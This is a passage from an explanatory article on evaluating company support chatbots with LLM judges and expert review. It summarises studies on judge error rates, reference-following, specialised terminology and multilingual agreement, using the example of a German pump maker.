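For the pump maker, identifier integrity would cover a reply that turns series T7 into T1, and issue identification a reply about heat pumps.

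Chhabra and colleagues compared two models, Llama-3.3-70B and gpt-oss-120b, on 237 short and 232 long support requests. On generic metrics in the style of Ragas, Llama scored higher on faithfulness (0.81 to 0.60 on the long requests) and gpt-oss on answer relevance (0.83 to 0.73), which doesn't tell a company which model to use. The new judge, GPT-4, scored gpt-oss higher on the long requests (0.81 to 0.71) and found no significant difference on the short ones. Llama itself, used as a second judge, also ranked gpt-oss higher.

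This clearer verdict is not necessarily more accurate. On the long requests, the generic faithfulness score was higher for Llama, while the new judge's grounding score was higher for gpt-oss (0.76 to 0.71), even though the two scores measure much the same property. Chhabra and colleagues did not compare the scores with whether the customers' problems were solved. Two experts did review 60 replies, and the judge matched their majority verdict on 88% of them for hallucination, 91% for identifier integrity and 84% for resolution alignment. Two experts form a majority only when they agree, so these figures may leave out the most debatable replies.

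### What companies did in 2025

Companies made little use of such tools in mid-2025. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* reports interviews held between April and June of that year with 13 practitioners from companies of different sizes. Most had people check the replies and retrieved documents for correctness and relevance. Two companies used a fixed set of questions for this, and two collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users. Only two practitioners named specific criteria, such as correctness or tone. The others relied mainly on their own experience.

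Two practitioners described automated methods. One had a system whose output was either correct or incorrect, so a program could check it against past queries. The other used a language model to score replies for qualities such as accuracy and friendliness. Two more planned to introduce automated tests.

The study suggests that companies lacked test sets for their own fields. Twelve of the 13 also rated their systems as not yet ready for large-scale use, and reading the replies by hand is practical while a prototype has few users. The practitioners came from the researchers' own network. The interviews are also well over a year old, so more companies may have automated their checks since. Unlike the automatic scores, an expert reading the replies can catch an error in the retrieved passage. Someone from the quality department knows that the period is 18 months, even if the passage gives a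 different figure. A user's thumbs-up doesn't provide this check, because the employee asked the question without knowing the answer.

### Correcting a judge with a small expert sample

Experts cannot read every reply, but they can measure how often a judge is wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. A judge passes most of the correct answers and, by mistake, some wrong ones:

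share passed = accuracy × (1 − strict error) + (1 − accuracy) × lenient error

Solving for the accuracy gives

accuracy = (share passed − lenient error) / (1 − strict error − lenient error)

Suppose the pump maker's experts check 200 randomly chosen replies and find 160 correct and 40 wrong. The judge had rejected 16 of the correct ones, a strict error of 0.10, and passed 12 of the wrong ones, a lenient error of 0.30. Over 1,000 other replies from the same month, the judge passes 80%, so the corrected accuracy is (0.80 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 83%. If the judge passes only 65% of replies the next month, the corrected accuracy is 58%, a drop of 25 points compared with 15 in the raw score.

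Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of error of about 9 points for the first month and 12 for the second. The experts' own count is more precise for the first month, giving 80% with a margin of 5.5 points. The correction is most useful in the second month, when the experts have labelled nothing new, but using it then assumes that the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades. Judges graded two models' answers to biology questions, and for one judge the denominator of the formula was 0.38 with the first model's answers and 0.09 with the second's. A smaller denominator magnifies mistakes in the numerator more, so a one-point mistake becomes 1.7 points at 0.60 and 11 points at 0.09. Reusing one model's error rates for the other can reverse a comparison,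 and in one subject it produced a confident estimate in favour of the worse model. If the pump maker changes the chatbot's model, the experts need to label a new sample.

Another method, PPI++, starts from the experts' count and uses the judge only to adjust it:

accuracy = experts' accuracy + λ × (share passed in the log − share passed in the experts' sample)

The factor λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible, and it shrinks towards zero if the judge is poor. In the example, the judge passed 78% of the experts' sample and λ is about 0.47, so the estimate is 0.80 + 0.47 × 0.02 = 81%. This reduces the margin from 5.5 to 4.7 points, about as much as 78 more expert labels would. In Fiedler's simulations, this method performed better than the first when the judge was weak, though a bad judge still adds little. *The RAT* (2026) found that judges on a public test set passed too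 many wrong answers, and concludes that adding such verdicts to 200 human labels may provide more data without making the result much more certain.

### Combining the checks

No single check would find all the errors in the pump maker's log, but they fail in different places.

| Check | Error it can catch | Error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reference set | an answer that has become wrong since the last change to the system | anything outside the set; changes to the rules |
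| Faithfulness | an invented period or condition | "24 Monate" from an old manual |
| Label for sufficient context | a search that missed the rule | a clear but false passage |
| Labels for series, date and status | a withdrawn manual, the wrong series | a document with a wrong label |
| Repeated answers | an unstable guess | the same error every time |
| Expert review of a sample | any error, if the expert looks up the rule | rare errors that the sample doesn't include |

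The automatic checks can run on every reply. If the label marks the passages as insufficient and the model answered anyway, it may have guessed. If the passages were sufficient but faithfulness is low, the model probably misread them or added something. Together, the label and the faithfulness score help developers decide whether to work on the search or on the instructions to the model.

Experts should then review two separate groups of replies. The first is a random sample, the only group that gives a fair estimate of accuracy. The second contains replies that a check has flagged or on which two checks disagree, because experts will find more errors per hour there. Pooling the two groups without weights would make the chatbot look worse than it is, so the company should weight the results, as Feng and colleagues did.

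The experts need to look up the current rule themselves. If they see only the question, the reply and the retrieved passages, they will just repeat the faithfulness check by hand and accept 24 months too.

A written rubric keeps experts and judges to the same standard, but it also needs testing. *RAGAL* (2026) describes an assistant for a government help desk that can propose solutions but cannot carry them out. The first rubric told the judge to compare the assistant's replies with what the human operator had done, so the judge penalised it for only proposing solutions, and 60% of its replies appeared to be hallucinations. People found the mistake by reading 20 of the verdicts. With a corrected rubric, they considered about 76% of the next 21 verdicts sound. The team now bases decisions on totals for each application, and a person must confirm any single verdict before it can change the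 document collection.

Each reply that an expert has corrected can go into the reference set, so the question about the seal change would have a reference answer the next time the pump maker tests a new model. Finding other unforeseen questions still requires large random samples, because an error that affects one reply in 100 has about a 60% chance of not appearing in a sample of 50.

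## Grading specialised vocabulary and languages other than English

An LLM judge's weights lack the company's rules, just as the chatbot's do, so the judge has to follow the reference answer or the retrieved passages, even where they conflict with its training. For the pump maker, it has to do this in German and with the company's own abbreviations.

### When a judge overrides the reference

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges follow a reference that contradicts their parametric knowledge. They took questions from four public datasets and replaced each reference with a false one of the same type, such as another person's name. For a question about the best goalkeeper, they changed the reference from Gianluigi Buffon to Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. They also generated two full-sentence answers per question, one matching the true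 reference and the other the false one.

Each judge graded both answers twice, once against each reference. A judge that follows its instructions accepts an answer if it matches the reference in front of it, whatever is true in the real world. Lee and colleagues measured how much accuracy a judge loses when the reference is false:

accuracy gap = accuracy with the original references − accuracy with the swapped references

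They tested 13 judges. The table shows the gap in percentage points for some of them when the replacement was a random answer of the same type.

| Judge | Natural Questions | SciQ (science questions) | PopQA | FreshQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 48.7 | 27.1 | 32.8 |
| Llama-3.3, 70 billion parameters | 33.4 | 59.8 | 13.5 | 26.2 |
| Qwen-3, 30 billion parameters | 28.9 | 49.3 | 13.0 | 28.4 |
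| The same Qwen-3 model with thinking | 7.2 | 13.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

With swapped references, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ was 49.8%, about what guessing would give. The most common error was rejecting an answer that matched the false reference. Accuracy fell less when the false reference was plausible, such as the name of another goalkeeper, but GPT-4o still lost between 8.4 and 22.0 points.

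When Lee and colleagues used a judge's own wrong answer as the false reference, the gap almost disappeared, so the judges had not simply misunderstood the task. The gap was larger when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. These patterns suggest judges override a reference mainly when they have strong knowledge of the subject. Larger models did no better than smaller ones from the same family.

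Changing GPT-4o's prompt helped only partly. A more direct instruction cut its gap on Natural Questions from 37.3 to 22.5 points. Asking it to reason before the verdict narrowed the gap for most plausible replacements but widened it to 66.2 points for random ones on SciQ. Qwen-3's much smaller gaps with thinking suggest that training a model to think helps more than prompting it to reason.

GPT-5 followed the references almost perfectly, so a company with a strong current judge may never see this problem. The risk is greater with the small, cheap judges that companies often pick because they have thousands of replies to grade. Overriding a reference can occasionally be useful, such as when the reference is out of date, but an outside model has no basis for correcting a company's own rules.

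### Company terms that reuse ordinary words

Lee and colleagues swapped answers, not the meanings of words, so applying their results to company vocabulary is an inference. The results suggest that a judge is fairly likely to accept the reference "18 Monate", because judges mostly accepted references about obscure people and changing facts, and an outside model is unlikely to have a strong prior about one company's approval period.

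"WP" is riskier because a model probably associates it strongly with heat pumps. If an employee asks what "WP" stands for on the approval form and the reference is "Werksprüfung", a judge that overrides the reference could reject the correct reply and accept "Wärmepumpe". In a faithfulness check, the judge may likewise mark a claim about a WP approval as unsupported if the retrieved passage mentions only a *Werksprüfung*.

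Specialised terms made of ordinary words are harder to spot than abbreviations, which at least look unfamiliar. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) gives the example of "data controller", which in EU data protection law means the organisation that decides how and why to process personal data. Without that context, a model may take it to mean the user who owns the data. A judge that misread the term this way would mark a correct answer about a company's duties as a contradiction.

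### Standard definitions that models reject

Models can also misjudge specialist terms that are public. Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, took 4,618 definitions from an international standard and made a false version of each. A program deleted a necessary phrase from 2,678 of them and replaced important words in the other 1,940 with related but wrong ones. They then asked six model set-ups whether each definition was correct, without supplying the standard.

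| Model | Correct definitions accepted (%) | False definitions rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.6 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.8 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.2 | 96.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 32.9 | 89.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.2 | 92.1 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 16.3 | 96.2 |

Ejaz and colleagues had expected models to recognise correct definitions easily and miss subtle errors. Most models instead rejected nearly everything, which makes their high scores on false definitions less impressive. The average of the two columns is between 56% and 69%, and guessing would give 50%.

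The researchers also read 50 wrongful rejections per model. For five of the six set-ups, 86–98% of the explanations rested on a misreading or an invented fault. For the sixth, GPT-5.2 with reasoning, 62% of the criticisms were accurate but held the definition to too strict a standard.

Background knowledge sometimes kept a model from noticing a real error. The standard defines standby redundancy as the use of spare elements that stay inactive until a failure occurs "in a primary element". The false version left out those four words. GPT-5.2 with reasoning put them back in its own explanation and then accepted the definition as complete. A judge that has just read the exception for series T7 in the passages could similarly fail to notice that a reply about the pump maker's approvals omits it, and pass the reply.

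This test was harder than ordinary grading because the models had no reference. Ejaz and colleagues also used only one prompt, and asking whether a definition is correct may lead a model to look for faults. Newer models may do better, but the terms were public and the standard was probably in the training data. A judge without a reference would have even less information about a company's private terms.

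### Judges compared with subject experts

Studies that compare judges with experts often report how often the two give the same verdict. This figure can look high by chance, so many studies also use Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose an expert and a judge each pass 80 of 100 replies and give the same verdict on 80 of the 100. Two graders who passed 80% of replies at random would agree on 68%, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore only (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.38, despite the 80% agreement.

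In some specialist fields, language-model judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *PRBench* (2025), judges and two experts graded answers to 101 professional tasks by deciding whether each answer met written criteria. Kappa with the experts was 0.61 for GPT-4.1, 0.60 for o4-mini and 0.54 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.59 between the two experts. *InsightPro* (2026) found a similar match on 72 research ideas in 12 fields. GPT-6 Astra's scores had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of three experts, compared with 0.57 among the experts. A much smaller judge, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.43.

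Results in law were less consistent. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a judge with four legal experts on 50 appeal cases. Their scores had a correlation of 0.77 for consistency of the verdict but only 0.45 for consistency of the facts. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared several judges with one expert on human rights cases and found at best fair agreement (a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4). The sample had only 30 documents, too few for a reliable figure.

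*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which LLM judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of verdicts, with a median of 83%. The choice of human standard can greatly change the result. In one of the studies, a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%.

Agreement at the level of these experts would be too low a target for the pump maker. Experts disagree about the quality of a research idea or a legal argument because these are partly matters of opinion. An approval period has one correct value, so two people from the quality department should nearly always agree, and a judge should agree with them almost as often. The studies also cover fields with large public literatures, so they provide little evidence of how judges handle terms that only one company uses.

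### Word overlap outside English

Word-overlap graders have further problems in other languages, even with ordinary vocabulary. German joins nouns into compounds, and its words change form with their role in the sentence. Japanese has no spaces between words. The table shows token F1 for a few invented replies, with the text split at spaces.

| Reference | Reply | Correct? | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
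| Werksprüfung (works inspection) | Prüfung im Werk (inspection at the works) | yes | 0 |
| ein Jahr (one year) | nach einem Jahr (after one year) | yes | 0.40 |
| ein Jahr (one year) | ein Monat (one month) | no | 0.50 |
| 18か月 (18 months) | 有効期間は18か月です (the validity period is 18 months) | yes | 0 |

The English versions of the first two pairs would each score 0.80 if the grader ignored "the". In German, the compound shares no whole word with its paraphrase. "Ein" becomes "einem" after "nach", so the correct reply scores lower than the wrong one. The Japanese reply contains the exact reference, but Japanese is written without spaces, so each text counts as a single word and the two don't match.

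Comparing individual characters avoids the spacing problem but can score a wrong answer above a correct one. The correct Japanese reply has a character F1 of 0.53, while the wrong answer 12か月 (12 months) scores 0.75 because it differs from the reference by one digit. Another common way to write "18 months", 18ヶ月, also scores 0.75. A program that splits Japanese into words would help with the full sentence, but it would still have to recognise the two spellings as the same word.

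Languages that build long words from many endings cause similar trouble. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025) compared machine translations of a set of questions with professional ones. Most automatic measures of translation quality scored Basque lower than Spanish, Catalan or Galician. The researchers suggest Basque grammar may explain the lower scores, and they consider the translations good overall.

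Specialists also mix languages, in ways that vary by country. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, reports that a Japanese clinician generally preferred Japanese terms but kept English ones for many laboratory tests and scans. A Thai clinician kept far more English, because many technical terms have no authoritative Thai translation. A reply in the style Thai doctors use may therefore share few words with a reference written entirely in Thai, and a judge told to penalise mixed languages could wrongly mark it down.

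### Consistency across languages

An LLM judge doesn't need an answer to share words with the reference, but its verdict may still change with the language. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) had five models judge the same material in different languages, with a total of 25 languages across tasks that included reading comprehension, maths, translation, summaries and dialogue. Every answer was the dataset's own correct one, so a perfect judge would have accepted them all.

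Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters. Each language counts as one rater, so the measure is high if a judge gives the same verdict on an answer in German, Thai and Hindi. They report an average of about 0.3, but the individual results they list average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so a judge can be right almost every time and still have a low kappa. On the reading questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the correct answers. At that rate, its verdicts in two languages would match about 95.5% of the time by chance, and its kappa of 0.14 means they matched about 96.1% of the time. The few correct answers it rejected in one language were mostly different from the ones it rejected in another. These errors would barely change an average score, but they would matter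 much more on summaries, where GPT-3.5 accepted only 56% of the correct answers.

Verdicts in European languages were closer to those in English. On the reading questions, kappa between English and German or Spanish verdicts was 0.30 to 0.61. On maths questions, kappa between English and Telugu verdicts was as low as 0.002 for Llama-3.3. Neither larger models nor a model trained specifically for many languages was reliably more consistent. Because all the answers were correct, the study can't show whether judges accept wrong answers more readily in some languages.

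Translating the judge's instructions does not reliably improve its grading. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compared nine ways of prompting four open models as judges in 27 languages and collected more than a million scores from 1 to 5. On the same material, instructions in the language of the answer raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. Most of the answers were human-written references, so higher scores were usually better. Gemma's gain may partly reflect the unusually low scores it gave with the plain English prompt. The choice of judge explained about seven times as much of the variation in scores as the choice of prompt.

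### Agreement with people who speak the language

Consistency across languages matters to a company that compares its German chatbot with its English one. But it doesn't show that the grades are correct, because a judge that accepted every answer in every language would be perfectly consistent. If the pump maker only wants to know how often the German chatbot is right, it needs a judge that agrees with German-speaking experts, even if that judge is unreliable in Thai.

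Calvo Figueras and colleagues found good agreement between judge models and people in several smaller languages. Both decided whether 400 answers per language were truthful, and the table shows Cohen's kappa between them. The researchers trained some judges only on English examples and others also on machine translations into the other four languages.

| Judge | Training examples | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
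|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | English | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | English | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion parameters | all five languages | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The last judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, though the comparison between people used only 50 answers per language. Spanish, Catalan and Galician are closely related, so good results there are less surprising than the 0.60 for Basque, which has no known relatives. The Llama judge scored 0.71 in English but 0.20 in Basque, so checking a judge in English may reveal little about how it does in another language.

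Simple decisions also seem to transfer well. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), judges decided whether a model had complied with a request for misinformation or refused it, which is much easier than checking a technical claim. They typically matched human annotators on more than 85% of replies, but agreement was lower and more variable in Igbo.

Cruz Blandón and colleagues tested judges on a task closer to the pump maker's, deciding whether retrieved passages support each sentence of an answer. For their test set, native speakers wrote 250 questions in each of five languages, including German, instead of translating them from English. Native annotators labelled 2,322 sentences from the answers. Three annotators independently labelled a sample of ten answers per language, and their agreement on faithfulness (Fleiss' kappa) was between 0.70 and 0.88, with 0.81 in German.

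The judges did much worse than this human agreement might suggest. Averaged over the five languages, the best judge had a balanced accuracy of 72.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o mini did best in English and Qwen 2.5 in the other four languages, but the differences between the two models outside English could be due to chance. Both models date from 2024, so a current judge would probably score higher.

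In Romanian, how often Gemini judges agreed with native speakers depended on the model and the method. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) took 100 extracts from recent government documents and had Gemini write a question about each, with a good and a flawed answer or context. Two native speakers chose the better of each pair, and the researchers counted how often Gemini judges agreed. The table shows the agreement in Romanian and, after the slash, in a comparison set in English.

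| Judge | Faithfulness, checked claim by claim (%) | Answer relevance, comparing two answers (%) | Context relevance, counting needed sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 / 98 | 90 / 73 | 79 / 90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84 / 94 | 80 / 92 | 93 / 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87 / 98 | 77 / 82 | 0 / 8 |

Creanga and Dinu conclude that judges perform worse in Romanian. This holds for most of the results, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro's on answer relevance. The older model also beat the newer ones on faithfulness, so a company can't assume that an upgrade will improve its judge. They attribute Flash's 0% to weak reasoning, but guessing would give 50%. A consistent preference for the flawed context, or ties counted as disagreements, would explain the 0% better.

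The faithfulness figures are probably too optimistic for real use. Each pair contained one answer that Gemini wrote from the document and one it wrote without the document, and the difference is easy to spot. Gemini also judged test material it had written itself, and models tend to rate text in their own style more highly.

*HealMed* compared a judge's scores with those of medical experts, both from 1 to 5, on 45 free-form answers each in Thai, Chinese and Japanese. The concordance coefficient in the table is 1 when two sets of scores are identical.

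| Language | Experts' average | Judge's average | Judge within one point of the experts (%) | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 95.6 | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 88.9 | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64.4 | 0.11 |

The judge agreed best with the experts in Thai, the language with the fewest digital resources of the three, so the amount of training text can't be the whole explanation. Different experts worked on each language, and the Japanese experts rated nearly all answers highly, which leaves little variation for a judge to match. In Chinese and Japanese, the judge and the experts differed most on whether an answer agreed with the reference, with the judge scoring 0.62 and 1.04 points lower, respectively. A company's judge makes the same decision when it compares a reply with "18 Monate".

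### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy for unfamiliar terms is to give the judge a glossary. Ejaz and colleagues recommend defining important terms explicitly, as engineers already do in requirements documents. The judge described in *TermJudge* (2026), which grades terminology in translations, cannot work without a glossary of the field. Its agreement on whether a term was right was about 12 points lower for terms that occurred only once and were missing from the glossary than for terms that recurred.

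A glossary also seems to help the model that writes the answers. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, worked with an assistant for building equipment at Trane Technologies. Without definitions, the model interpreted abbreviations such as AHU (air handling unit) and MAT (mixed air temperature) differently between sessions. With a glossary in the prompt, its answer was better in 77 of 100 runs of one fixed task, but this is weak evidence because the same model wrote and judged the answers. Freeman and colleagues later changed the method to insert only the terms each question needs, which could avoid the distraction that long lists caused at Ontario Power Generation.

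Clear instructions help both people and model judges. In an early trial, Cruz Blandón and colleagues found that annotators often disagreed about whether an answer was faithful. Agreement improved greatly once the annotators followed a step-by-step flow chart. Adding their guidelines to GPT-4o mini's prompt raised its balanced accuracy from 59.7% to 71.6%. The pump maker's quality department could write such guidelines in German and include the rule that a reply must mention T7 if the question doesn't name a series.

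Using several judges is more useful for avoiding a poor judge than for improving on a good one. Fu and Liu let three open models vote on each answer. On the reading questions, the vote had a consistency of 0.32, compared with 0.07 for the least consistent model and 0.36 for the most consistent. The vote was more consistent than the best single model on only two of the five tasks. Voting also can't correct an error that all the judges share. If none of them has seen the glossary, they may all read "WP" as "heat pump".

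None of this replaces checking the judge in the language it will grade. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used LLM judges across several languages or in languages with few digital resources. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge's grades with human judgments or established answers in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a judge for dialogue in five languages but checked it only against English ratings. Eight papers reported no such check, and in 15 the researchers used a single family of models.

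The survey recommends having speakers of each target language check a sample in that language, and documenting who those speakers are. It also advises keeping older measures alongside the judge. One of these, chrF, compares short sequences of characters and can show when a reply is in the wrong variety of a language.

Translating an English test set is a poor substitute for such a sample. *HealMed* compared machine translations of medical questions and reference answers with versions that experts had revised. Judges gave models lower scores on the revised versions in 18 of 24 combinations of language and dataset. The differences were at most 0.15 points out of 5, but they suggest that judges may favour the literal wording of machine translation over the way doctors write.

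The pump maker could take 100 real German replies, half of them containing company terms, and have two people from the quality department grade them before the judge does. If the judge rejects many more correct replies in the half with company terms, it probably needs a glossary. If the judge does badly in both halves, the German or the instructions may be the problem. The pump maker would need a separate sample in English for the foreign subsidiary.

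The company can also repeat the test that Lee and colleagues devised. It would replace "18 Monate" with "30 Monate" in a copy of the test set and check whether the judge now accepts "30 Monate" and rejects "18 Monate". To test terms, it could swap the two meanings of "WP". These checks take no expert time, so the company can run them every time it changes the judge.
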